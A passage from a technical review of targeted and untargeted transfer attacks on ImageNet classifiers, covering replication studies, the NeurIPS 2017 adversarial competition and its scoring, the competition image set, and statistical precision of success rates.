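| ResNet-50 | 11.9 / 34.5 | 36.8 / 57.3 | 22.2 / 47.9 |
| VGG-13 | 2.6 / 10.5 | 10.8 / 29.1 | – |
| VGG-16 | 2.6 / 14.1 | 12.8 / 35.0 | 42.1 / 72.1 |

The VGG-16 row shows how much the choice of models in the ensemble matters. The ordinary attack reached the target for 2.6% of the images with an ensemble of two models, neither of them a VGG, and for 42.1% with an ensemble of five, two of which were VGGs. The number of models alone cannot explain the difference, because the five-model ensemble did worse on ResNet-152 than the four-model ensemble, which contained more ResNets.

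The variance-reduced attack raised the rate in every cell, by a factor of 1.6 to 5.4. The comparison is not quite fair, because both attacks ran for 20 rounds but the variance-reduced one computed 20 gradients in each, so it used twenty times as much computation.

Step size also mattered. In a separate test on 1,000 images, the best step for the ordinary targeted attack was about 15, close to the limit of 20. The basic iterative method of 2016 used a step of 1. More rounds made targeted transfer worse with a step of 5 but better with large steps. Wu and colleagues suggest that many small steps fit the image too closely to the source models, though they say they do not fully understand the effect.

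### What the studies replicate

The table lists the main settings and results. "Size" is the limit on the largest change (ε) or the RMSD, on the 0 to 255 scale. Targeted rates are top-1 except where marked.

| Study | Source and victims | Images | Target choice | Size | Untargeted rate | Targeted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | one source; 5 models | 100 | by hand, distant | RMSD about 23 | 80% | 1.55% |
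| Liu and colleagues | four sources; 5 models | 100 | by hand, distant | RMSD about 17 untargeted, 30 targeted | 94–100% | 11–46% |
| Su and colleagues | one source; 18 models | up to 1,000 | random and least-likely | ε about 26 to 77 (iterated attack) | near 100% within some families, often much lower between families | generally lower than untargeted (top-5); no average given |
| Dong and colleagues | one source; 4 ordinary models | 1,000 | – | ε = 16 | 52% with momentum | not reported |
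| Dong and colleagues | six sources; ordinary victims | 1,000 | not stated | RMSD up to 16 untargeted, 48 targeted | 81–90% | 17–22% |
| Dong and colleagues | six sources; adversarially trained victims | 1,000 | not stated | RMSD up to 16 untargeted, 48 targeted | 56–67% | 1.6–2.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | two to five sources; ordinary attack | 5,000 | not stated | ε = 20 | 55–98% | 2.6–42% |

The gap between untargeted and targeted transfer rates appears in all four studies, with different models, attacks and software, and with up to fifty times as many images as in 2016. In one pair of results from Wu's team, the ensembles were nearly the same. Untargeted images made on three ResNets fooled VGG-13 84% of the time, while VGG-13 assigned the target class to 11% of targeted images made on the same three ResNets plus a DenseNet.

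The failure of one-step targeted attacks is equally consistent. These attacks rarely reached the target on the source model in the 2016 experiment or on any of Su's 18 models, and Dong's team found success rates of 0.7% or less on both the ensembles and the victim models.

The later studies also support the 2016 finding that ensembles can raise targeted transfer above 10%, and Wu's results show that this does not require the RMSD of about 30 used in 2016. With ε = 20, which rules out an RMSD that large, Wu's four-model ensemble achieved 30 to 37% on ResNets and 11 to 13% on VGG networks, compared with 38 to 46% and 24% in 2016. The models and probably the targets differ, so the drop cannot be attributed to perturbation size alone.

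Dong's ensembles did worse even though they used more models and larger perturbations. The three adversarially trained models may be part of the reason, since attacks on most of the ensembles had to fool all three, but the researchers did not run the targeted attack without them.

The single-source rate of 1.55% has much weaker support. Su and colleagues also found generally low rates across 306 model pairs, but their success criterion and image sizes differ too much from Liu's to confirm the number. Liu's 100 images are still the only evidence for 1.55% as a top-1 rate.

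### Do 1,000 classes explain the low rate?

According to the notes published with the Dong team's attack code (dongyp13, *Targeted-Adversarial-Attack*), targeted attacks transfer poorly, both in the team's own experiments and in other entries to the 2017 competition. The suggested reason is that ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the boundary between any two of them may not have the same properties in different models.

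This combines a claim about boundaries with a claim about the number of classes. The first fits the ensemble results, since including a related model in the ensemble helped, and models from one family plausibly have more similar boundaries. The second is harder to assess. Ten classes have 45 pairs and 1,000 classes have 499,500, most of them as unrelated as a French bulldog and a kite. Few training photographs lie near the boundary between such classes, so training may not constrain where each model places it. But CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of tiny colour photographs, also has unrelated classes, such as frog and lorry, so distance in meaning could matter more than the number of classes.

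None of the four studies measured targeted transfer on data with ten classes, which would be the obvious test. Wu and colleagues ran transfer experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but only with untargeted attacks. Their one-step attack on digits had untargeted transfer rates of 29 to 64%. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, 3 to 7% of the images would be classified as any chosen target by chance, which is more than the 1.55% on ImageNet.

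A fair comparison therefore has to remove chance hits. Suppose that the attack sends a fraction f of the victim's errors to the target class, and that the rest fall at random among the K − 1 wrong classes. Then:

share of errors on target = f + (1 − f) / (K − 1)

If the targeted images in 2016 caused as many errors as the untargeted ones, this share was about 1.9% and f was about 1.8%. With ten classes, the same f would raise the share only from 11.1% to 12.8%, and distinguishing the two would take roughly 1,400 errors. A much higher f with ten classes would support the explanation. The cleanest test would be to train the same architectures on 10, 100 and 1,000 ImageNet classes, so that the type of photograph stayed the same.

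The ImageNet results show that the number of classes cannot be the whole explanation. Wu's ordinary attack reached its target on VGG-16 only 2.6% of the time in one case and 42.1% in another, though the model had 1,000 classes both times. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* later reported strong targeted transfer between ordinary ImageNet models by training a generator network to produce the changes, so having 1,000 classes does not prevent it. *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* attributes part of the difficulty to the attack itself, because the gradient shrinks as the rounds go on and momentum makes each step too similar to the one before.

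## What did the NeurIPS 2017 competition show about targeted attacks?

In 2017, Google Brain ran a public contest between attacks and defences as part of the NeurIPS conference. The best targeted entry made the defences output the target class 40% of the time. This is about 26 times the 1.55% that Liu and colleagues had found with a single source model, but the two figures measure different things, because many defences contained networks that anyone could download and the leading targeted attacks aimed directly at those networks. Teams that tested their attacks on other networks found almost no targeted transfer.

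### Rules

Kurakin and colleagues, who include the organisers and several of the leading teams, describe the contest in their 2018 report. It had separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. In the final round, 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks faced 107 defences. Every entry was a program that the organisers ran. An attack received clean images, a perturbation limit and, in the targeted track, a target class for each image. It returned altered images and could not query any defence. Each defence then received the altered images and returned one class label per image.

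The organisers computed the final scores on 5,000 images they had kept secret. They split these into batches of 100 and drew ε, the limit on how much an attack could change a pixel value, at random for each batch from 4, 8, 12 and 16. If an attack changed a value by more than ε, they reduced the change to ε. Each program had 500 seconds per batch and earned nothing for batches it did not finish in time.

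### Scoring

The score of a targeted attack a was:

score(a) = (1 / (|D| · N)) · Σ_d Σ_k [ d(a(x_k, t_k)) = t_k ]

D is the set of defences, N is the number of images, and x_k and t_k are the k-th image and its target class. The square bracket equals 1 if defence d outputs the target class and 0 otherwise.

The targeted score is the targeted transfer rate averaged over all the defences, and the untargeted track used the untargeted rate in the same way. The targeted score uses the top-1 criterion and no prefiltering. It also averages over four perturbation limits, so it is hard to compare with a rate measured at ε = 16 alone.

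A transfer test also requires that the attacker has no access to the victim model, and the organisers could not guarantee this. They withheld the defence programs from the attackers, but a team that guessed which public network a defence contained could compute that network's gradients exactly.

### Results

The table lists the five best scores in each attack track and the best score among the simple baseline attacks that the organisers supplied.

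| Track | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.774 | 0.769 | 0.756 | 0.346 |
| Targeted | 0.402 | 0.369 | 0.368 | 0.365 | 0.348 | 0.200 |

The winning targeted attack scored about half as high as the winning untargeted attack. The baseline scores were closer, but the untargeted baseline used the one-step fast gradient sign method, while the targeted baseline used an iterative attack, apparently with 20 iterations.

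The organisers appear to have scored the attacks against 105 defences, a number inferred from the published raw counts. The winning targeted attack had 211,161 hits and a normalised score of 0.402211. Dividing the hits by the score gives 525,000, which is 105 defences times 5,000 images. The untargeted winner's 410,363 points and score of 0.781644 give the same total. The number also fits the rule that a defence counted only if it labelled every image, which two of the 107 entries presumably failed to do.

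The success rate is less precise than its 525,000 trials suggest, because the same 5,000 images appear 105 times and many of the defences shared a network. Its main uncertainty comes from which defences teams chose to submit, rather than from sampling error, and a different set could have produced a very different number.

After the contest, the organisers calculated each attack's worst-case score, which is its success rate against the defence that resisted it best. The untargeted winner scored 13.6% and the runner-up 34.1%. Every targeted attack scored 0, because each had at least one defence against which it never produced the target class on the 5,000 images. The upper end of the exact 95% interval for that success rate is 0.07%.

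Kurakin and colleagues attributed the targeted attacks' worst-case scores of zero to these attacks being much weaker than untargeted ones. That is probably right for the best defences, but a worst-case score depends only on the defence the attack did worst against. A faulty defence that gave every image a label outside the 1,000 classes would also have reduced every targeted attack's worst-case score to zero, while giving every untargeted attack a perfect score against that defence.

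### How the winning team chose its models

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. Its attacks used the momentum method of Dong and colleagues, who were on the team. While preparing its targeted entry, the team observed no transfer at all, so it stopped trying to fool unknown models and attacked networks it expected defenders to use.

The team gave most of the weight to two networks, the ordinary Inception v3 and an Inception-ResNet-v2 trained with ensemble adversarial training (called the hardened Inception-ResNet below). At ε = 4 it attacked only these two, with weights of one third and two thirds. At the larger limits it weighted each at 4/11 and added three adversarially trained versions of Inception v3 at 1/11 each.

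| TSAIL entry | Networks attacked | Rounds | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| Targeted, ε = 4 | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Targeted, ε = 8, 12 or 16 | 5 | 20 | 100 |

The last column multiplies the number of networks by the number of rounds. The totals are similar because every entry was limited to five seconds per image. The team's untargeted attack used a broad set of networks, including ordinary ones from several families. Its targeted attack ran more rounds against fewer networks, which helps to reach the target on those networks but does little for transfer to others.

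The targeted entry also changed the update rule:

g(k+1) = μ · g(k) + ∇J(x′(k), t) / std(∇J(x′(k), t))

x′(k+1) = x′(k) − α · clip( round(g(k+1)), −2, 2 )

Here std is the standard deviation of the gradient's values. The usual rule takes only the sign of g, so nearly every pixel value moves by the same amount in every round. The new rule rounds g to a whole number between −2 and 2, so a pixel value can stay the same or move by one or two steps. This allows the attack to move the image in more directions.

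Other teams also concentrated on known networks. The ninth-placed targeted entry attacked Inception v3, an adversarially trained Inception v3 and the hardened Inception-ResNet (toshi-k, *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017*). According to *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (2018), these three networks were the organisers' official baseline defences.

The third-placed targeted team, FatFingers, worked on hitting all the networks in an ensemble at once. Liu and colleagues had minimised the negative logarithm of the average target probability. FatFingers instead averaged the logarithms, which gives an upper bound on the older loss:

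−log( (p₁ + … + p_M) / M ) ≤ −( log p₁ + … + log p_M ) / M

The difference matters when one network is hard to fool. In the earlier example, with three networks at 0.98 and a fourth at 0.02, the new loss is 0.99 instead of 0.30, so fooling the fourth network lowers the loss much more. In the team's tests, the new loss produced more targeted successes for a given number of rounds. FatFingers also dropped a network from a round once its loss was small enough, because the adversarially trained networks needed many more rounds than the ordinary ones.

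### Direct tests of targeted transfer

The FatFingers team also measured transfer from single source models. They made targeted images on each of ten networks, using ten iterations of an attack, and tested them on many other networks using 1,000 images. The attacks generally succeeded on their source model, even when it was adversarially trained. They lowered accuracy on other networks, but the team describes how often they hit the target class as "close to zero".

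This is a closer replication of the 2016 single-source result than the studies by Su, Dong and Wu. It tests single sources, counts exact hits on the target class and uses ten times as many images as Liu and colleagues did. It supports a very low targeted transfer rate, but it can't confirm the 1.55% figure because the result is summarized only in words.

*CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018) reports a more revealing test of the winning targeted attack. While preparing for a follow-up contest, the researchers ran the attack against networks inside and outside its ensemble, using the 1,000 public development images and the later contest's perturbation limit of 32, twice the 2017 maximum.

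Two of the victim models were the leading defences from 2017. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) describes the winning defence, from team TSAIL, in full. This defence averaged the logits of four networks and placed a denoiser in front of each one. The denoiser was a second network trained to cancel the effect of adversarial changes. The runner-up, from a team called iyswim, used only the hardened Inception-ResNet. It resized each image by a random amount, placed it at a random position in a larger frame, and averaged the predictions over 30 such versions.

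| Victim | Did the targeted attack use its network? | Untargeted, 7 rounds | Targeted, 10 rounds | Targeted, 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | yes | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Hardened Inception-ResNet | yes | 98.5% | 87.4% | 96.4% |
| NASNet | no | 92.9% | 0.12% | 0.52% |
| TSAIL defence | two of four, without denoisers | 69.9% | 0% | 0% |
| iyswim defence | yes, without the random resizing | 71.5% | 0.05% | 0.84% |

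The untargeted attack fooled NASNet, an ordinary classifier that neither attack used, on 93% of the images, while the targeted attack produced the target class on about 0.1%, the chance level for random targets. NASNet misclassified only 1.9% of the clean images, so its ordinary mistakes explain very little of the untargeted rate. Running the targeted attack for a hundred times as many rounds raised its rate only to 0.5%, so too little time does not explain the low rate. Some of the percentages correspond to less than one image in 1,000 and are probably averages over repeated runs.

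The untargeted attack used an ensemble of eight source networks, while the targeted attack used five, four of them adversarially trained. This narrower choice of sources may account for part of the gap on NASNet. It cannot explain the results on the iyswim defence, where the targeted attack had full access to the only classifier, and random resizing and padding still reduced its success rate from 87% to almost zero.

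The perturbation limit of 32 also somewhat inflates the untargeted attack's success rates. When *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* repeated the winning untargeted attack with ε drawn from the contest's four values, the attack's average success rate on the top three defences was 34%. This is about half the rates in the table, but still far above those of the targeted attack at the limit of 32.

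### How much of the 40% came from shared networks?

Adversarial training on ImageNet required more computing resources than most teams had, as Sharma and colleagues point out, so defenders relied on the few adversarially trained networks that others had released. Attackers could download these networks too, so both sides chose from the same few.

The hardened Inception-ResNet was the most important of these networks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which introduced it, reports that it finished first among 70 defences in the first trial round in August, with an accuracy of 95.3% averaged over all the attacks. The paper also reports that most of the final submissions built on the network after its makers released it to the public. According to *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019), the top four defences all built on it, and each added some processing of the image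 before classification.

In the final round, the same network alone came 56th, with an accuracy of 77.3%. The attacks had improved since August, so the network's release cannot explain all of the 18-point fall. But iyswim's defence, which added random resizing in front of the same network, scored 92.4% against the same final attacks. The network had evidently become easy to attack for anyone who could compute its gradients, and fairly simple processing removed most of that advantage. These accuracies combine untargeted and targeted attacks, so they show the effect of access in general but not its size for targeted attacks.

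The fourth-placed defence, by Yerkebulan Berdibekov, needed little processing. It replaced each pixel value with the median of a 2 × 2 block and averaged the predictions of several adversarially trained networks. In a test at ε = 16, an attack on an ensemble that included all of these networks caused errors on 99% of images without the median filter and 43% with it. This test counted any wrong class as a success. The filter would probably reduce the success rate even more for an attack that must produce one particular class.

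A simple model shows whether the overlap was large enough to explain the winning score. Let s be the share of defences that behaved like a network the attack had used, w the hit rate on those defences, and b the hit rate on all the others. Then:

score = s · w + (1 − s) · b

If the attack always succeeded on the known networks and never on the others, s would be 40.2%, or 42 of the 105 defences. If w was 87%, the lower of the two rates on known networks in the ten-round test, s would be 46%, or about 48 defences. Both numbers are plausible. A majority of the 107 entries is at least 54 defences, and an average hit rate of 78% on 54 defences would account for the whole score. The best of them certainly had much lower rates because their image processing blocked the attack, but defences that used plain Inception v3 or one of the other attacked networks would have added hits.

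The baseline attack is consistent with this pattern. Sharma and colleagues note that the contest's example attacks used Inception v3 as their source model. An attack that always succeeded on 21 defences and never on the rest would score 0.200. The leading teams roughly doubled that score after adding the adversarially trained networks to their ensembles.

Genuine transfer may have contributed to the score, and the earlier ensemble experiment by Dong and colleagues helps bound how much. At ε = 48, their highest targeted rate on a network outside the ensemble was 18%. Suppose the contest attack also reached 18% on every defence that did not use one of its networks (b = 18%). This is a generous assumption, since ε never exceeded 16 in the contest and many defences were adversarially trained. With w at 100%, s is then 27%, and the shared networks still account for two thirds of the score. If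 b is instead 1%, which is closer to the later test results, they account for more than 98%.

So the overlap probably explains most of the 40%, and perhaps nearly all of it. Calculating the exact share would require the hit rate on each defence and a list of the networks inside it. A defence that averaged one attacked network with several others could also have had a hit rate anywhere between those of the two groups in the model.

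### Augmentation hurt targeted attacks

Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, tried to improve transfer by augmentation. In each round of the attack, Huang's program slightly rotated, stretched or tilted the image in several random ways, computed a gradient for each version and averaged the gradients. The attack's changes to the image should then depend less on the exact position of each pixel, and therefore less on the details of any one network.

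The ensemble attack worked well when untargeted. At ε = 16, its images fooled Inception v4 92% of the time and two adversarially trained networks 58% and 63% of the time, though none of the three was in the ensemble.

Augmentation severely reduced the success of targeted attacks, even on the networks whose gradients the program used. The networks usually still misclassified the images, but as a class other than the target. Huang therefore left augmentation out of the targeted entry and concluded that the attack "does not transfer well and is not robust".

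One likely reason is that augmentation makes the targeted task much harder. A targeted image has to be classified as the same class in every transformed version, while an untargeted image only has to be misclassified, and the wrong class can differ each time. The time limit left few rounds to find a targeted image that met this requirement. The results of Sharma and colleagues support this explanation. With ten rounds, adding random resizing and padding to the winning 2017 attack lowered its success rate on the hardened Inception-ResNet from 87% to 18%. With 1,000 rounds, the rate rose to 92%. Augmentation later became one of the more successful ways to make targeted attacks transfer.

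The ninth-placed entry, by toshi-k, had a milder form of the same problem. It smoothed the gradient across neighbouring pixels to encourage transfer. Strong smoothing did no harm in the untargeted attack, but in the targeted attack smoothing sometimes lowered the success rate, so toshi-k had to set its level very carefully.

### The 2018 contests

Of the two contests that followed in 2018, only CAAD 2018 kept the 2017 scoring. Its rules were nearly the same, but it fixed ε at 32 and told teams in advance. It allowed 1,000 seconds for 1,000 images, or one second per image instead of five, on a faster graphics card. Sharma and colleagues won both attack tracks. Their targeted entry still relied partly on guessing the defenders' choices, since they replaced Inception v3 in the ensemble with another adversarially trained network that they thought defences were more likely to use. They also smoothed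 the gradient and applied random resizing and padding in half of the rounds. In their tests with ten rounds, smoothing alone raised the targeted success rate on NASNet from 0.12% to 29.6%.

The other contest, the Adversarial Vision Challenge at NeurIPS 2018, did not measure transfer rates at all. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, explain that an attack could send up to 1,000 inputs to the defending model for each image and see the class it predicted each time. The images were small, 64 pixels on each side, and had 200 possible classes. There was no perturbation limit. The aim was to reach the target class with as small a change as possible, and the score was the median size of the change over all images and the five best defences:

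score(a) = median over images x and defences d of ‖x′ − x‖

A lower score was better. The distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, so for images of the same size it is a constant multiple of the RMSD. An attack that failed to produce the target class received the distance from the clean image to a uniform grey one, according to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Targeted Attack Track)*. The median therefore does not directly show how often an attack failed, and it can't be converted into a targeted transfer rate.

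Several leading entries nevertheless used transfer as a starting point. The winning targeted team, Petuum-CMU, made images on two of its own adversarially trained ResNets, tested them on the defence, and kept the successful image with the smallest change. The team JeromeR, which won the untargeted track, took attack directions from a collection of its own models and searched along each one for the point where the defence's prediction changed. This worked very well for untargeted attacks, but targeted searches often failed to reach the target class. When that happened, JeromeR's targeted entry, which still came third, submitted a training photograph of the target class instead of an altered version of the original image.

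## What is in the competition's image set, and how has it been used since?

The organisers of the 2017 contest collected 6,000 photographs, released 1,000 for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final scores. Researchers still use the development images to compare transfer attacks, partly because each image comes with an assigned target class. However, the photographs are unusually easy to classify, and 1,000 images are too few to measure an attack success rate near 1% precisely.

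### How the organisers made the set

Kurakin and colleagues chose ImageNet's 1,000 classes because they wanted a task that was hard enough to be interesting but familiar enough for teams to reuse existing classifiers. They gathered photographs that had never appeared in a public data set, so that teams were unlikely to have overfitted to them. They labelled the photographs with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They scored the development rounds in August and September 2017 on the 1,000 released images.

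Some later papers give a different origin for the images. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026), for example, describes the 1,000 images as coming from ILSVRC 2012, the ImageNet contest dataset. The organisers' account is more reliable. The difference matters because most source and victim models were trained on the ILSVRC 2012 training images, and a model may respond differently to a photograph from its training data.

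A file that accompanies the images gives two class numbers for each image. The example code in *Getting Started with the NIPS 2017 Adversarial Learning Challenges* (Hamner, 2017) names these columns TrueLabel and TargetClass.

The class numbering can cause mistakes. Hamner's code uses a version of Inception v3 with 1,001 outputs, where 0 is an extra background class and the ImageNet classes run from 1 to 1,000. Many other classifiers number the same classes from 0 to 999. If a researcher forgets to subtract one, almost every correct prediction looks like an error, and the measured untargeted rate is near 100%. The targeted rate may still look normal, because the attack and the test use the same wrong target class.

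### How did each image get its target?

The organisers' report does not explain how they assigned the targets. Kurakin and colleagues refer only to "the chosen target label" for each image. Hamner's guide shows 16 examples, with targets such as meat loaf for a giant panda, a mailbox for a grand piano and a safety pin for a library. These targets look random, but someone could also have picked distant classes on purpose. Even if 5% of the wrong classes were close in meaning to the true one, 16 random draws would contain no close pair 44% of the time.

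*On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) provides better evidence. It tested three attacks with the official targets, and DenseNet-121 classified 42.6%, 54.7% and 72.5% of the images made on ResNet-50 as the target class. Another test chose each target by its rank in the model's predictions for the clean image. With the 500th-ranked class as the target, the rates were 43.1%, 53.6% and 71.0%. Random assignment of the official targets would produce this close match, because a randomly chosen wrong class has an average rank of about 500. With the least likely class as the target, the rates fell to 25.1%, 38.2% and 52.8%.

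Zhao and colleagues do not name the models used in the ranking test, so the match could be a coincidence. Random assignment is still the most plausible explanation, and the calculations below assume it.

### Why researchers kept using it

Teams that use the official targets all attempt the same 1,000 image-target pairs, so differences between their results can't come from one team choosing easier targets. Because the images have ImageNet labels, teams can also use almost any public ImageNet classifier as a source or victim without retraining it.

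The set is small enough that long attacks can be run on every image in a reasonable time. Zhao and colleagues ran 300 rounds per image, which took about three seconds on one graphics card. At that speed, the whole set takes about 50 minutes for each combination of attack and source model, while ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take about 42 hours.

The set is still widely used. Wang, Ge and colleagues chose it for their 2026 benchmark, and *IDATA* (2026) calls it "a standard benchmark for transferability evaluation". Many papers that use it do not measure targeted transfer. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), for instance, tests only untargeted attacks and does not use the target column.

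Two papers that use the set may attack different versions of the images. The originals are 299 pixels on each side. Zhao and colleagues kept that size, but *IDATA* and the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues reduce the images to 224 pixels on each side, which leaves 56% as many pixels for the attack to change.

In 2017, nobody had tuned an attack to the set's 1,000 images. Researchers have since had nine years to try out ideas on them, and some of the improvement they report may not carry over to new images.

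### The images are easy for classifiers

An ordinary Inception v3 network misclassifies 21.6% of ImageNet's validation images. On the 1,000 development images, Sharma and colleagues measured clean error rates of 3.1% for the same architecture, 3.5% for the hardened Inception-ResNet and 1.9% for NASNet.

The labelling method probably explains much of the difference. A classifier proposed each label, and a person checked it. If the organisers discarded the photographs that the classifier mislabelled, the remaining ones would be easy for other models too, because different ImageNet classifiers tend to misclassify the same photographs. The organisers may also have preferred clear photographs of single objects, which would make the set easier to classify.

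Easy images probably lower the success rate of untargeted attacks. Classifiers get fewer of them wrong before any attack, and a photograph that a classifier recognises with confidence may need a larger change to be misclassified. The effect on targeted attacks is harder to predict, since the attack must reach a distant class whether the original was easy or not. Liu and colleagues introduced a similar bias in 2016 by keeping only images that all five of their models classified correctly.

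### How precise is a rate from 1,000 images?

For a true rate p and n independent tests, the 95% margin is approximately:

margin = 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

| Number of images | Margin at a true rate of 1% | Margin at a true rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (development set) | ±0.6 points | ±3.1 points |
| 5,000 (secret set) | ±0.3 points | ±1.4 points |
| 49,950 (validation images for one target) | ±0.09 points | ±0.4 points |

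At a success rate of 50%, a margin of 3.1 points is small enough to distinguish a strong attack from a mediocre one. At 1%, the margin is more than half the rate, and the approximation is rough because it is based on about ten hits. The exact interval for ten hits in 1,000 is 0.5% to 1.8%, so the development set is too small to distinguish Liu and colleagues' 1.55% from a rate of 1%.

Fixed targets allow a more precise comparison between two attacks because both face the same tests. Suppose one attack scores 50% and the other 53% on the 1,000 images. If the two samples were independent, the margin on the difference would be 4.4 points, too wide to show that the second attack is better. But if the attacks had different outcomes on only 100 images, the margin would be about 2 points. This calculation requires the result for each image, which a table of overall rates does not provide.

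The set is too small to give a useful success rate for any single target class. With 1,000 images and 1,000 classes, each class is the target of one image on average, and random assignment would leave about 370 classes with none. If a class has one image and the attack succeeds on it, the observed rate is 100%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5% to 100%.

### Ten targets for every image

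Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) used a very different design, which they call "10-Targets (all-source)", in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*. They took ten target classes from an earlier study. For each one, they attacked every ImageNet validation image except the 50 that belonged to the target class. This gives 49,950 images per target and 499,500 tests for each pair of models. They reported the top-1 targeted rate, averaged over the ten targets.

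They also used two variants. The smaller, "10-Targets (subset-source)", uses only images from the other nine classes in the group, so there are 450 images per target. The larger has 100 targets, one drawn at random from each of 100 groups of ten classes.

The ten-target design suits their generator attack, which needs a separately trained network for each target. Ten targets require ten networks per source model, while the competition set could require up to 1,000. For this reason, *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (2021) leaves earlier generator attacks out of its test on the competition set. Its own method covers all the classes with 20 networks, each trained for 50 targets.

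Attacks that optimise each image separately need no training, but at three seconds per image, they would take more than 17 days to produce the 499,500 images in the ten-target design. Generators therefore need less compute for the ten-target design than for the competition set, while iterative attacks need more.

| | Competition development set | 10-Targets (all-source) |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 new photographs | 49,950 validation images per target |
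| Targets | one assigned to each image | the same ten for all images |
| Tests per pair of models | 1,000 | 499,500 |
| Rate for a single target class | not measurable | precise |
| Coverage of the 1,000 classes as targets | broad | ten classes |

The success rate on the competition set estimates how often an attack makes a model assign an easy photograph to an arbitrary class, whereas the ten-target rate covers almost any ImageNet photograph but only ten particular classes.

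The large number of tests makes the ten-target rate look more general than it is. At a rate of 50%, treating all 499,500 tests as independent gives a margin of 0.14 points, but that margin doesn't cover the other 990 classes. If the true rates for different target classes had a standard deviation of 15 points, the average over ten targets would have a standard error of 15/√10, or 4.7 points, even if the targets were a random sample. Adding images would not reduce this error. On the competition set, nearly every test has a different target, so the 3.1-point margin already includes the variation between targets.

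The variant with 100 targets shows that the original ten were easier than average. With ResNet-50 as the source, the success rates of Naseer and colleagues' attack fell by 4 to 9 points on four ordinary victims when the number of targets increased from ten to 100. Two older generator attacks lost 10 to 18 points on the same victims, so the choice of targets also affected the gap between attacks.

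Comparing results from the two designs directly can therefore exaggerate an attack's advantage. Naseer and colleagues report a success rate of 81.6% for their generator from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 with ten targets. The best attack of Zhao and colleagues, which directly raises the target class's logit, reached 72.5% on the same pair with the official competition targets. When Zhao and colleagues ran both attacks on the competition images with ten targets each, the generator scored 79.6% and their own attack 75.9%, which narrowed the gap from about 9 points to less than 4.

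The ten-target design was also used for a large test of the simplest kind of attack, projected gradient descent from a single source model. With ε = 16, targeted success rates across 12 pairs of ordinary models ranged from 0.2% to 1.9% and averaged 1.0%. The average is close to the 1.55% from 2016, although the models, targets and perturbation sizes differ.

### Should images the victim already misclassifies count?

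Naseer and colleagues attacked all the validation images outside the target class, including those that the victim misclassified before the attack. Other researchers remove such images first. The effect of removal depends on the victim's clean error rate, e. Write u and s for the untargeted and targeted rates on images that the victim classifies correctly when clean, and u′ and s′ for the rates on the rest. Without removal, the reported rates are:

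untargeted rate = (1 − e) · u + e · u′

targeted rate = (1 − e) · s + e · s′

An attack rarely corrects a misclassification by accident, so u′ is usually close to 100%. The table assumes that u = 50%, u′ = 100% and s = 1%, and that misclassified images are twice as easy to push to the target (s′ = 2%).

| Images, with Inception v3 as the victim | Clean error | Untargeted rate without removal | Targeted rate without removal |
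|---|---|---|---|
| Competition development set | 3.1% | 51.6% | 1.03% |
| ImageNet validation set | 21.6% | 60.8% | 1.2% |

Removing the clean errors would return both rows to 50% and 1%. On the competition set, removal makes little difference to either rate for ordinary models. On the validation set, it can lower the untargeted rate by more than 10 points while barely changing the targeted rate. Keeping the errors therefore tends to widen the gap between untargeted and targeted transfer.

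Removing images that the victim misclassifies without an attack can matter on the competition set too, if the victim is a defence that damages the image. Sharma and colleagues tested a defence that randomly deleted pixels and filled them in again, and it misclassified 22.2% of the clean development images. A one-step untargeted attack made on Inception v3 succeeded against it 46.2% of the time, so clean errors could account for almost half of the attack's apparent successes.

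*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) illustrates which comparisons remain safe when clean errors are not removed. It reports untargeted attacks on 2,000 validation images, two per class, and does not mention removing clean errors. Images made on adversarially trained sources lowered accuracy to 13% for adversarially trained victims and 27% for ordinary victims. Part of this difference may have existed before the attack, because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. But the same adversarially trained victims kept 48% accuracy when the sources were ordinary models. Clean errors cannot explain the fall from 48% to 13%, because both tests used the same victims and original photographs.

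Researchers who remove misclassified images must also decide which models' errors to consider. If they remove the images that each victim misclassifies, every victim has a different set. If they keep only images that all the models classify correctly, the victims share one set, but it is smaller and easier, and adding a weak model shrinks it further. The organisers of a later contest, described in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), avoided a small set by starting from the full validation set. They selected 15 images per class that their victim models classified correctly, for a total of 15,000, and used 5,000 in each of the contest's three stages.

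## How much does the choice of target class change the rate?

The choice of target can change the targeted transfer rate severalfold. Zhao and colleagues tested one attack on the same images and models, with the same settings, and changed only the target. The victim model output the target class for 90% of the images when the target was the highest-ranked wrong class for the clean image, and for 25% when it was the lowest-ranked class. The early ImageNet studies chose their targets in different ways, and Dong's and Wu's teams do not say how they chose theirs.

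### Ways to choose a target

| Policy | Rule for choosing the target | Does it depend on a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw one of the 999 wrong classes, all with equal probability | no |
| Distant in meaning | Pick a class unlike the true one, by hand or with a hierarchy of word meanings | no |
| Close in meaning | Pick a similar class, such as another dog breed for a pug | no |
| Fixed rank | Take the class at a set place, such as the 10th, in the model's prediction list for the clean image | yes |
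| Least likely | Take the class at the bottom of that list | yes |

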